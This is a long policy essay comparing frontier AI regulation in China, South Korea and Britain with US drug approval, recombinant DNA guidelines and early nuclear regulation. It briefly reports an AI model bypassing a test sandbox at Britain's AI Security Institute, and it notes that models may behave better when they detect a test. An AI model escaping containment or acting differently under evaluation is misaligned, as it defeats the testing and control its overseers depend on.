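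China has no general AI law that could turn this guidance into duties. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its 2023 legislative plan, but Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed in November 2026 that no national AI law existed. The country's planning agency had just promised to speed up work on one, repeating a promise from July reported in ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Two days after Caixin's report, legislators adopted laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica and ratified a treaty creating a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). They did not adopt an AI law. Hangzhou and Xiamen published draft local AI regulations in July, but the titles refer to promoting the industry.

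Officials seem to know that the law has not kept up with AI risks. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a system to control those risks to be created quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

### Does China show that a state can hold back AI releases?

Some of the richest companies in the world accept that they need the Chinese state's clearance before release. Baidu waited more than five months to open its chatbot to everyone. Apple launched its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024, but their Chinese filing was extended to tablets and laptops only in November 2026, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The regulator may not have caused that whole delay, since Apple also had to find Chinese partners. The check has not stopped the industry from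 growing, and companies filed about 500 new services in the first ten months of 2026.

The objection that China checks for the wrong thing is largely right, at least for catastrophic risk, and it applies to how the tests are run as well as to the choice of questions. A content test takes fairly little work, because a company's own staff can mark 1,000 answers against a list. To find out whether a model can attack computer networks, skilled people have to give it tools and time and watch what it does. The model may also behave better when it detects a test, as TC260 notes in its own framework. We can therefore learn little from China's experience about whether officials could run a good examination for dangerous abilities, or how long companies would have to wait for the results.

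The check also comes too late to prevent accidents during testing, because it applies only when a company offers a service to the public. The EU's research exemption leaves a similar gap.

The Chinese government also has a much stronger motive to control content than to slow down frontier models. The Communist Party has censored media for decades, and the CAC had the offices, staff and legal powers to do this before chatbots existed. TC260's framework describes AI innovation and development as the first priority. If the government saw loss of control as an equally urgent threat, it could add new tests to the filing without building a new system. It would then have the same difficulty as everyone else in deciding what counts as a safe result.

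China is good evidence that a government can make AI companies wait before releasing a model, despite the companies' power and speed. But the CAC has hardly tried to recognise catastrophically dangerous models, so China provides no evidence that a government can do that.

### South Korea's suspended fines and Britain's missing bill

South Korea has put into law some of what China leaves to guidance. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, about 13 months after the National Assembly passed it. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as California's, must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. They must also set up a system for handling safety incidents and report to the science ministry. But the decree that sets the threshold adds further conditions, and officials acknowledged around the time the act took effect that no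 existing model met them.

The penalties are weak as well. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The ministry can fine a company that fails to tell users they are dealing with AI, but a developer that neglects its duty to reduce risks faces a fine only if it disobeys an order to correct the violation. The ministry also suspended all fines for at least a year, so it cannot impose any before January 2027, more than two years after the vote.

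The suspension makes sense for small companies, many of which complained that they did not know what the law required. It is harder to justify for a developer that can afford to train a frontier model. An order from the ministry would matter more to such a company than the fine, because the ministry can tell it to stop or correct what it is doing. It is unknown whether the ministry would give that order to a large foreign developer.

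Britain has still not passed its promised AI law. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the plan more cautiously that July, and ministers prepared a short bill to make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. They postponed it in early 2025, reportedly to align with the Trump administration. By June 2025 they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant a delay until at least 2026. This tied a fairly narrow safety measure to a bitter dispute between AI developers and the creative industries.

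Britain has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, mostly with the developers' cooperation. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox, or sealed test environment, at the institute in August 2026. Unlike China's standard, the institute's testing covers this ability, but the institute has no legal power to delay a release or order a developer to fix what it finds.

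## Medicines: from labelling law to proof before sale

Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and works. American drug regulation is better evidence than China's filing system that officials can use the time before a release to judge whether a product is dangerous. Congress built this system in three steps, in 1906, 1938 and 1962, and each time public outrage helped pass a bill that Congress was already considering.

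### A law about labels

Before 1906, the US federal government had little power over medicines made and sold inside the country. Reformers had been proposing a general food and drug law for more than 25 years. The Senate passed one in February 1906, the month Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about filthy conditions in the meat industry. Public anger over the book helped get the bill through the House. The new law made it illegal to sell adulterated or mislabelled medicines across state lines, and companies had to name certain dangerous ingredients, such as alcohol and opium, on the label. They could still sell almost any mixture if they described it truthfully.

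Officials could seize a mislabelled product or prosecute its maker, but only after it was on sale, and they had to prove their case in court. In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that the law did not cover false promises of a cure. Congress banned such promises the next year, but only if the seller intended to defraud people. The government later went to court over Banbar, a worthless diabetes remedy that competed with insulin. The FDA recounts that the government showed Banbar did not work but lost because it could not show that the manufacturer meant to cheat anyone. The good-faith exception in California's SB 53 is somewhat similar.

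### Seizing a poison over a word

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an effective drug against bacterial infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and in September it began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide across the country. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). A few animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported it, but the law did not require safety tests or prohibit the sale of poisonous medicines.

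A New York doctor told the FDA about the deaths on 14 October, three days after doctors in Tulsa had alerted the American Medical Association. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists then searched for the remaining bottles, checking thousands of sales slips and asking around in small towns. With help from state and local officials, they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons.

The FDA's only legal ground for seizing the product was misbranding. The word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA could not have charged the company with any violation, and many more people would probably have died. Massengill paid a fine of about $26,000. The FDA had capable inspectors but hardly any rules for them to enforce. The EU's AI Office has almost the opposite problem, with wide legal powers but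 a small safety unit.

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been in Congress since 1933. By 1937 legislators had settled most of their disputes about it, but it still had not passed. After the deaths, they added a section requiring companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The bill became law in June 1938.

### Sixty days at a time

Under the 1938 law, the FDA had 60 days to object to an application. If it did nothing, the company could start selling, so an overworked reviewer could let a drug onto the market by falling behind.

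In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in dozens of countries that some women took for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had been at the agency for a month. She recalled finding it "just too positive", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. She and two colleagues, a chemist and another pharmacologist, judged it "incomplete in many respects", according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

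That judgment was enough to stop the sale, and Kelsey never had to prove that the drug was dangerous. She told Merrell within the 60 days that its evidence was inadequate, and when the company sent more, the period began again. She kept this up for more than a year, despite what the FDA describes as constant pressure from the company. In early 1961 she read a British doctor's report of nerve damage in patients who took thalidomide, and she asked for more data, including on its safety in pregnancy. In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed thousands of babies, mostly in Europe.

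But Kelsey could not keep thalidomide out of the country altogether, because the 1938 law exempted drugs that doctors were still testing, and hardly anyone supervised these tests. Merrell supplied more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, including 624 women reported as pregnant. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that ten babies were born with deformities after their mothers took tablets from American sources early in pregnancy.

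### A bill waiting for a disaster

The Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962. By then, opponents had badly weakened a bill in Congress from Senator Estes Kefauver, who had spent years investigating drug prices. Three months later a stronger version became law with no votes against it, although Congress had dropped most of Kefauver's proposals on prices and patents.

After 1962 a company needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug and could no longer start just because a deadline had passed. Before testing a drug on people, it had to submit the results of earlier tests and a detailed plan, and the rules generally required patients' consent. It also had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug worked, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Many earlier applications had relied on little more than doctors' testimonials. The drug company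 Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic ten years later. The law clearly required much more evidence, but the drugs were different, so it does not explain all of the increase.

The requirement to show that a drug worked responded to an older complaint that people were paying for useless medicines. It had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The rules on testing and explicit approval were much more relevant to the disaster. In 1938, by contrast, the most important part of the law was the section Congress had added because of the deaths. Having a bill already drafted lets legislators act before the public loses interest, but they may also pass provisions that don't address the disaster.

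Not every disaster leads to a law. Dinitrophenol, a slimming drug of the 1930s, killed and blinded people for years, and the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, was still complaining about it in 1937. Massengill's elixir killed its victims within weeks and was obviously the cause, so Congress probably found those deaths much harder to ignore. The AI break-ins of 2026 had no such victims. If something worse happens, Congress will probably start from a bill like the FRONTIER Act, so the details of such bills matter even while the bills are stuck in committee.

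### Checking the drugs already on sale

The 1962 law also required the FDA to find out whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 worked. The agency paid the National Academy of Sciences to make a first assessment of more than 3,400 of them, according to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. By 1984 the FDA had judged 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided. Companies had to stop selling a drug once the FDA finally ruled that it lacked evidence of effectiveness, so roughly three in ten came off the market.

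Some of the remaining cases have taken decades. In May 2026 the FDA issued its final decision on a group of hormone tablets, in a proceeding that began in 1976, and a few other cases are still open. Companies may keep selling a drug while its case is open. In a separate review of medicines sold without prescription, an expert panel accepted weak evidence for phenylephrine, a decongestant. The FDA didn't announce plans to revoke the drug's approval for oral use until November 2024, about 50 years later, as Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* explains.

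A company loses sales for every month that approval of a new drug is delayed, so it has a strong reason to answer the regulator's questions. If the drug is already on sale, the company keeps earning money from it during the review, so it benefits from delay. A government that started to require proof of safety for AI models would face the same problem with models already in use, and it could not recall a model that people had downloaded.

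### Reputation as a source of power

Large companies defer to the FDA for reasons beyond its legal powers. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that much of the agency's influence came from its reputation among doctors, scientists, politicians, the public and the companies. The thalidomide story made the agency look competent and protective, and attacking it became politically risky. Companies planned their research around what they thought reviewers would accept, and dropped some drugs without waiting for a rejection. The agency also shaped how researchers think, for example by writing into its rules the three phases of human trials that are now standard around the world.

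Carpenter also showed that the FDA had been extending its role before Congress formally did so. The 1938 law mentioned only safety, but Seidman cites 1964 testimony by the FDA's commissioner, George Larrick, that officials had already been considering whether lifesaving drugs worked, because a strict reading of "safety" would have banned insulin. A new AI regulator lacks the FDA's reputation, so it probably has to rely more on its formal powers at first.

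An agency that depends on its reputation may also become too cautious, because people are much more likely to notice a harmful drug than the absence of a useful one. FDA Commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained in the 1970s that he could not find one congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that a single suspicious official had been able to block them.

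When managers tried to speed up approvals, some reviewers accused them of giving in to the industry. A government investigation reported in 1977 that managers had sidelined sceptical reviewers, in some cases unlawfully. But it found that the industry did not dominate the agency, and that the managers had decided for themselves that approvals should be easier. A regulator can therefore become friendlier to companies without regulatory capture, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether capture has occurred.

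### Did the 1962 law do more harm than good?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had harmed patients more than it helped them. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas) reports that the number of drugs with a new active ingredient fell from 233 in 1957–61 to 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how the number of new drugs followed demand, measured for instance by the number of prescriptions. He then used the model to estimate how many new drugs there would have been after 1962 without the law, and attributed the whole difference between that estimate and the actual number to the law.

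He then looked for a matching gain. If doctors had been wasting money on useless new drugs before 1962, demand for those drugs should have fallen over the first four years as doctors learned that they didn't work. Demand hardly fell, so Peltzman concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. He estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300–400 million through fewer new drugs and less information, and about $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss was $250–350 million a year. His comparison of the safety benefits with the harm from delay was much more speculative, because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented.

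In Senate hearings, the FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed fairly steady. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier decline, and the second claim depended on the FDA's own view of which drugs were important. The senators had a better objection, doubting that demand was a good measure of a drug's value, since doctors may keep prescribing a useless one. The FDA's review of older drugs gives this some support. It found about three in ten ineffective, while the expert ratings Peltzman used suggested fewer than one in ten. The two figures are not directly comparable, however, because the FDA's review also covered many combinations and new versions of existing drugs.

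The biggest problem with Peltzman's study was that other things had changed around 1962. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more careful, safety tests had become more sophisticated, and the easiest discoveries may already have been made. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared the United States with Britain, which had a similar drug industry but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research spending, with 1966–70 set at 100.

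| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Research became less productive in Britain too, so the American law cannot explain the whole decline. But American productivity fell by more than three quarters right after 1962, while British productivity fell more gradually until Britain tightened its own rules. Grabowski and colleagues assumed that whatever caused the British decline before 1971 would have happened in America anyway. Even on that cautious assumption, tighter regulation multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3 and accounted for more than a third of the total increase in cost.

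Peltzman was probably right that the law slowed innovation, but wrong to blame it for the entire decline. The pharmacologist William Wardell strengthened the case against delay by studying individual drugs. He concluded that Britain had gained more from getting new drugs early than it had lost from their side effects. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau conceded that some drugs available only abroad could be improvements, which the agency had denied a year earlier.

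Later evidence is mixed. Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* found that the fast approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. But companies had first tested those vaccines on tens of thousands of people, so this is a better argument for quick reviews than for accepting weak evidence. Scientific American's *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* reported that Yale researchers had found that 71 of the 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 later had a major safety problem, such as a withdrawal or a severe new warning. Even a demanding approval process misses many safety problems, so the regulator has to keep monitoring drugs after they go on sale.

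Requiring approval for AI models would also delay useful products, and no one would hold hearings about the people who went without them. However, a model that escaped its developer's control could hurt people who never used it and might be impossible to recall, whereas a bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, and officials can stop its sale. These differences justify more delay for the most dangerous models than Peltzman would have accepted for drugs, but not for AI products in general.

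### Paying for faster reviews

By the late 1980s people with AIDS were protesting outside the FDA because they could not wait years for treatment. In 1992 the agency created a faster route for drugs against serious diseases. A company could win approval with indirect evidence, such as a better blood test result, if it promised to confirm the benefit later. A 1997 law expanded the fast routes and allowed approval based on a single clinical trial. Critics such as Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen thought standards had fallen significantly, according to The Scientist's *Is the FDA's drug review process breaking down?*.

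Congress also passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA commits to review deadlines. Reviews became considerably faster. The companies accepted the fees because they cannot sell a drug until the FDA has reviewed it. An AI company that only has to publish a safety framework doesn't have this reason to want a well-staffed regulator.

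The fees give the industry some influence, because Congress has to renew them every five years and the FDA negotiates the terms with the companies first. Deadlines can also put pressure on reviewers. In 2008 Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though FDA staff disputed some of the data. A missed deadline no longer puts a drug on the market, as it did under the old 60-day limit, so a reviewer with concerns can still refuse approval.

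Letting companies promise evidence after sale has worked less well than requiring it beforehand. *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that hundreds of these studies are behind schedule. Once a product is on sale, the agency can no longer withhold approval, which is its best means of pressure.

The Trump administration's staff cuts have strained the system since 2025. The FDA's drug centre shrank from 6,044 employees in autumn 2024 to 4,888 at the end of 2025, according to FDA's *Net Hiring Data*. Most reviews of new drugs stayed on schedule in 2025, but one analysis, reported in The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, found that only 78% of all drug approvals in the second half of the year came on time, compared with the usual 85–90%. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026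 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*), and it got another acting commissioner at the end of that month (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Since 1962, a shortage of reviewers has mainly made companies wait longer, whereas under the 1938 law cuts on this scale could have let drugs reach patients because nobody had time to object.

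## Recombinant DNA: safety rules attached to research money

Congress gave the FDA the power to keep a medicine off the market, but it never passed a similar law for recombinant DNA, a new way of altering genes that began to worry biologists in the 1970s. Instead, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, wrote safety rules and made its grants conditional on following them. The rules strongly constrained university scientists, who needed NIH's money, but constrained everyone else much less.

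Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They can put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply and may gain new properties from it. Some scientists feared they might accidentally create bacteria that caused disease or resisted antibiotics, especially as their usual laboratory species, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off the riskiest experiments, such as those with toxin genes or tumour viruses. Nobody had been hurt and no law required anyone to stop, but scientists seem to have complied.

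### Matching containment to risk

In February 1975, more than 140 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the danger. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

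| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that are unlikely to make the host more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that sprays droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria |
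| High | Work that could create a severe danger to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

One precaution was to use weakened bacteria. Scientists could breed strains that hardly survived outside a laboratory, so a careless worker would be less likely to start an outbreak. They agreed to postpone a few experiments that seemed too dangerous even with these precautions, including any with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

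Berg and colleagues conceded that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted the strictest precautions at the start, to be revised as evidence came in. This is very close to what Collingridge recommended five years later, because a laboratory rule is easy to relax, while an escaped microbe may be impossible to recapture.

### Whom the guidelines bound

On 23 June 1976, NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, issued detailed guidelines based on the Asilomar scheme. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the guidelines at first applied only to NIH-funded research, and other federal agencies then extended them to their own grantees.

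Each institution had to set up a committee on biological hazards, but NIH made most of the decisions itself. Its central office interpreted the rules, and researchers needed its approval for every change to a project. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the scientists had preferred this arrangement because they did not want local committees second-guessing their experiments, but they soon resented the delays.

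A scientist who broke the guidelines could lose NIH funding. This was a serious threat to anyone who ran a university laboratory, and NIH could carry it out without proving a crime. But according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw an irreconcilable conflict of interest in letting the agency that funded most of this research also regulate it. His concern was reasonable, because to punish a laboratory, NIH had to cut off work that it had chosen to fund and wanted to succeed.

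Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law partly because guidelines would be easier to revise. But the first version needed revision within six months and was not revised until January 1979. NIH had not included a procedure for changing the guidelines, and its parent department then insisted on another round of public comments and hearings.

### Cambridge acts and Congress doesn't

A company that paid for its own research did not have to follow the guidelines. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could extend them to all recombinant DNA research in the country. The government tried to do without one, and the National Library of Medicine credits the FDA and other agencies with using existing powers to make the few private laboratories comply. Fredrickson, writing much closer to the events, said only that these efforts had helped explore an alternative to a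 law. He also admitted that NIH had limited means of protecting the trade secrets of companies that sent it their plans.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, closed the gap within its own borders. Harvard was planning a special laboratory for the research, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing, which fell on the day NIH issued its guidelines. In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on certain experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported. The council later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Meanwhile, a panel of residents studied the question and recommended allowing the research under extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council adopted the panel's proposals and voted down the complete ban Vellucci wanted (Dalton, in *City Council Approves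 DNA Research*).

The ordinance applied to any institution in the city that proposed to do the research, whoever paid for it. The Cambridge City Council required a manual of safety procedures, training for all laboratory staff, and review by a city biohazards committee, which could also visit laboratories. Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, credits the debate with leading to the city's biotechnology boom. That probably overstates the debate's effect, since MIT was nearby and the industry also grew in places without such an ordinance. But the rules clearly did not drive the industry out, and they may have helped by letting companies know the requirements before they moved in.

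Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, and none became law. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's bill and then rewrote it to have an independent national commission regulate the research. Scientists had paid little attention until February 1977, when NIH invited leading researchers to read passages from the proposed legislation, including those that set heavy penalties. Scientists and their professional organisations then lobbied hard against it. Some supporters of a law also wanted it to stop cities from setting stricter standards, which would have overridden Cambridge's ordinance, and other supporters refused to accept this.

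The case for a law was also getting weaker, because new evidence suggested that the most common experiments were safer than scientists had feared. The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths had pushed a stalled drug bill through Congress in 1938, but by 1978 recombinant DNA had hurt nobody, so no victims' families were pressing legislators to act.

### What happened to scientists who broke the rules

In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria. NIH's advisers had approved the plasmid, but NIH had not yet certified it for use. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. The journal *Science* revealed the breach that September, and senators questioned the scientists in November, but the laboratory kept its federal funding. In 1980 Ian Kennedy, a virologist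 at the university's San Diego campus, turned out to have cloned a different virus from the one he had permission to use. He resigned, and the inquiry did not settle whether he had known.

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, committed the most serious known breach. In July 1980 he tried gene therapy on two women with an inherited blood disease, one in Jerusalem and one in Naples, by giving them altered bone marrow cells. His university's ethics committee had not approved the experiment, and he had used recombinant DNA without proper permission. The treatment did not cure the patients and does not seem to have harmed them. After the *Los Angeles Times* reported the experiment that October, NIH investigated and found that Cline had violated both its recombinant DNA guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects. He lost some of his research funding,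 had to step down as head of his division, and needed special approval for further work of this kind.

Cline's case shows an advantage of funding rules. American regulators usually have little power over what a doctor does in an Italian hospital, but NIH could punish Cline because he depended on its grants at home. Enforcement was mild in all three cases. A career-ending penalty would have been hard to justify for a technical breach that the scientists had corrected themselves, but Cline continued to do research after experimenting on people without permission. Detection was also weak. NIH had no inspectors who routinely checked laboratory work, and the public learned of both the San Francisco and the Los Angeles cases from journalists.

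### Why NIH relaxed the guidelines

Molecular biologists, who knew much less about epidemics than about DNA, wrote most of the first guidelines. Fredrickson later regretted that specialists in infectious disease had not been more involved. In June 1977 NIH brought such specialists together at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Most of the research used *E. coli* K-12, a strain that had lived in laboratories for decades, and the experts considered it very unlikely that anyone could accidentally turn it into a germ that causes epidemics. It colonises the gut poorly and lacks several traits needed to cause disease.

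NIH also paid for a direct test. Two of its scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice should have caught the virus if the feared accident was possible, but hardly any did. Opponents had sued to stop the experiment, but a federal court let it go ahead in March 1978.

The revised guidelines of January 1979 exempted many experiments and relaxed the precautions for others. They also set out a procedure for future changes and gave local committees more responsibility. A year later, many scientists using the K-12 strain had to notify only their local committee. About 80% of all studies used K-12, so NIH no longer reviewed much of the field in advance. In 1981 its advisory committee voted to exempt research with K-12 and a few other hosts.

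The evidence justified relaxing the rules for K-12 but was weaker for other organisms. Some Falmouth participants complained that summaries of the meeting skipped over the separate question of whether K-12 could pass its new genes to hardier bacteria in the gut. The lack of reported illness was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because hardly anyone was looking for mild infections among laboratory staff. Still, the National Library of Medicine found that three decades of this research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen.

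### Did the scientists govern themselves well?

Admirers of Asilomar see it as a model of responsible science. The researchers raised the alarm themselves, paused work that could have made them famous, and accepted burdensome precautions against a hypothetical danger. NIH then turned their proposals into rules and relaxed them when the evidence justified it. Much of this is true, and the researchers' conduct compares well with that of the frontier AI companies, which have mostly made voluntary safety commitments while continuing to release stronger models.

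Critics such as the historians Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright have argued that the scientists kept control by defining the problem narrowly. The summary statement from Asilomar supports this view, since it covers accidental biological hazards but leaves out biological weapons, the ethics of altering human genes, and the question of who should decide. Defining the problem as laboratory accidents made molecular biologists look like the natural people to solve it. It also let them regard the matter as closed when accidents turned out to be unlikely, although gene editing and more dangerous pathogens later revived the questions they had left out.

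The story of self-government also leaves out a lot of outside pressure. Fredrickson writes that by 1976 the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were "losing their hold on the scientists". He issued the guidelines partly because towns were threatening to restrict or ban the research. Scientists also had good reason to follow NIH's rules while Congress was discussing much harsher ones. So where self-regulation worked, it was backed by both money and the threat of a law.

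The good safety record doesn't show how well the rules worked, because the danger was much smaller than people had feared. Even badly enforced rules would probably have produced the same result. Because Congress passed no law, privately funded work remained largely outside the system. Britain avoided this gap. From 1978, regulations under its general workplace safety law required all laboratories, including private ones, to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA experiments. Congress could have passed a similarly modest law and left the technical details to guidelines.

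### Scientists who don't need the money

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines prohibited this but set no penalty. Official investigators found that He had raised his own money, avoided supervision and used a forged ethics approval, so a threat to withdraw public grants would hardly have stopped him. In December 2019, after the children had been born, a court in Shenzhen used a general law against practising medicine illegally to sentence him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000). China has since made it a specific crime to implant gene-edited embryos.

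The United States still relies mainly on funding to control experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. No overarching federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). A separate programme regulates who may possess certain pathogens and toxins. On 5 May 2025, President Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025) called for a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. They missed the deadline (Reason, 2025) and published the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

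It bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment if they could seriously harm society, for instance making a pathogen spread more easily or reviving an extinct one. An independent board must review projects that might fall into these categories. The United States Government (2026) has also made the threat to researchers and their universities much heavier than in Cline's day:

- a violation can cost them their current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for life science grants
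- the board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers deny doing such work
- compliance becomes a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, so a university that lies about it risks the act's triple damages

Heavy penalties make vague definitions more harmful, because a cautious university may drop useful work rather than risk all its grants. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology fears the ban will hinder preparations for future outbreaks. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reported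 that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Outsiders can't easily judge such decisions, because the health department does not always share key information from its risk reviews with the public, as Congress's audit office, GAO, found.

NIH is also planning to replace the 1976 guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that would cover all biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research. Institutions would have to report every incident in the two most secure classes of laboratory. But the new policy, like the old one, would be a condition of NIH awards (NIH comparison, 2026).

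Private research is therefore still the main gap, fifty years after the first guidelines. A university that takes federal money for life sciences must now also report dangerous experiments that someone else pays for. A company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, although refusing may count against it if it later applies for federal money. Most frontier AI developers would be in the company's position under a comparable rule, because investors and customers pay for their models. Trump's 2025 order gave officials 180 days to write a strategy for privately funded research and propose any legislation it needed. According to the July 2026 policy, stopping all such work would take a new law, and a working group will explore the options.

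## Nuclear power: separating the regulator from the promoter

NIH regulated research that it also paid for. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a sharper conflict of the same kind, because Congress had told it both to get a private nuclear industry started and to protect the public from it. Congress split the agency in 1974, but some of its old attitudes survived in the new regulator until the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 forced the regulator and the industry to change. Since 2025, President Trump has been pushing the regulator back towards promoting nuclear power.

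### An agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology to private companies. It left the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for building weapons, encouraging commercial nuclear power and protecting people from its hazards. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000), by the regulator's official historian, officials mostly worried about falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain. They did care about safety, since an accident could have destroyed the young industry, but growth seemed more urgent.

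A reactor near Detroit shows how regulatory capture can happen. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to be sure that it could run there safely. But Congress was pressing the AEC to show progress. In June, before the AEC had decided whether to allow the reactor, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he would attend the groundbreaking in August.

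When Michigan's governor asked for the experts' report, the AEC refused to give it to him. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to approve construction, provided the company resolved the safety questions before operating the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, conceded that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but he feared delaying "a very important program".

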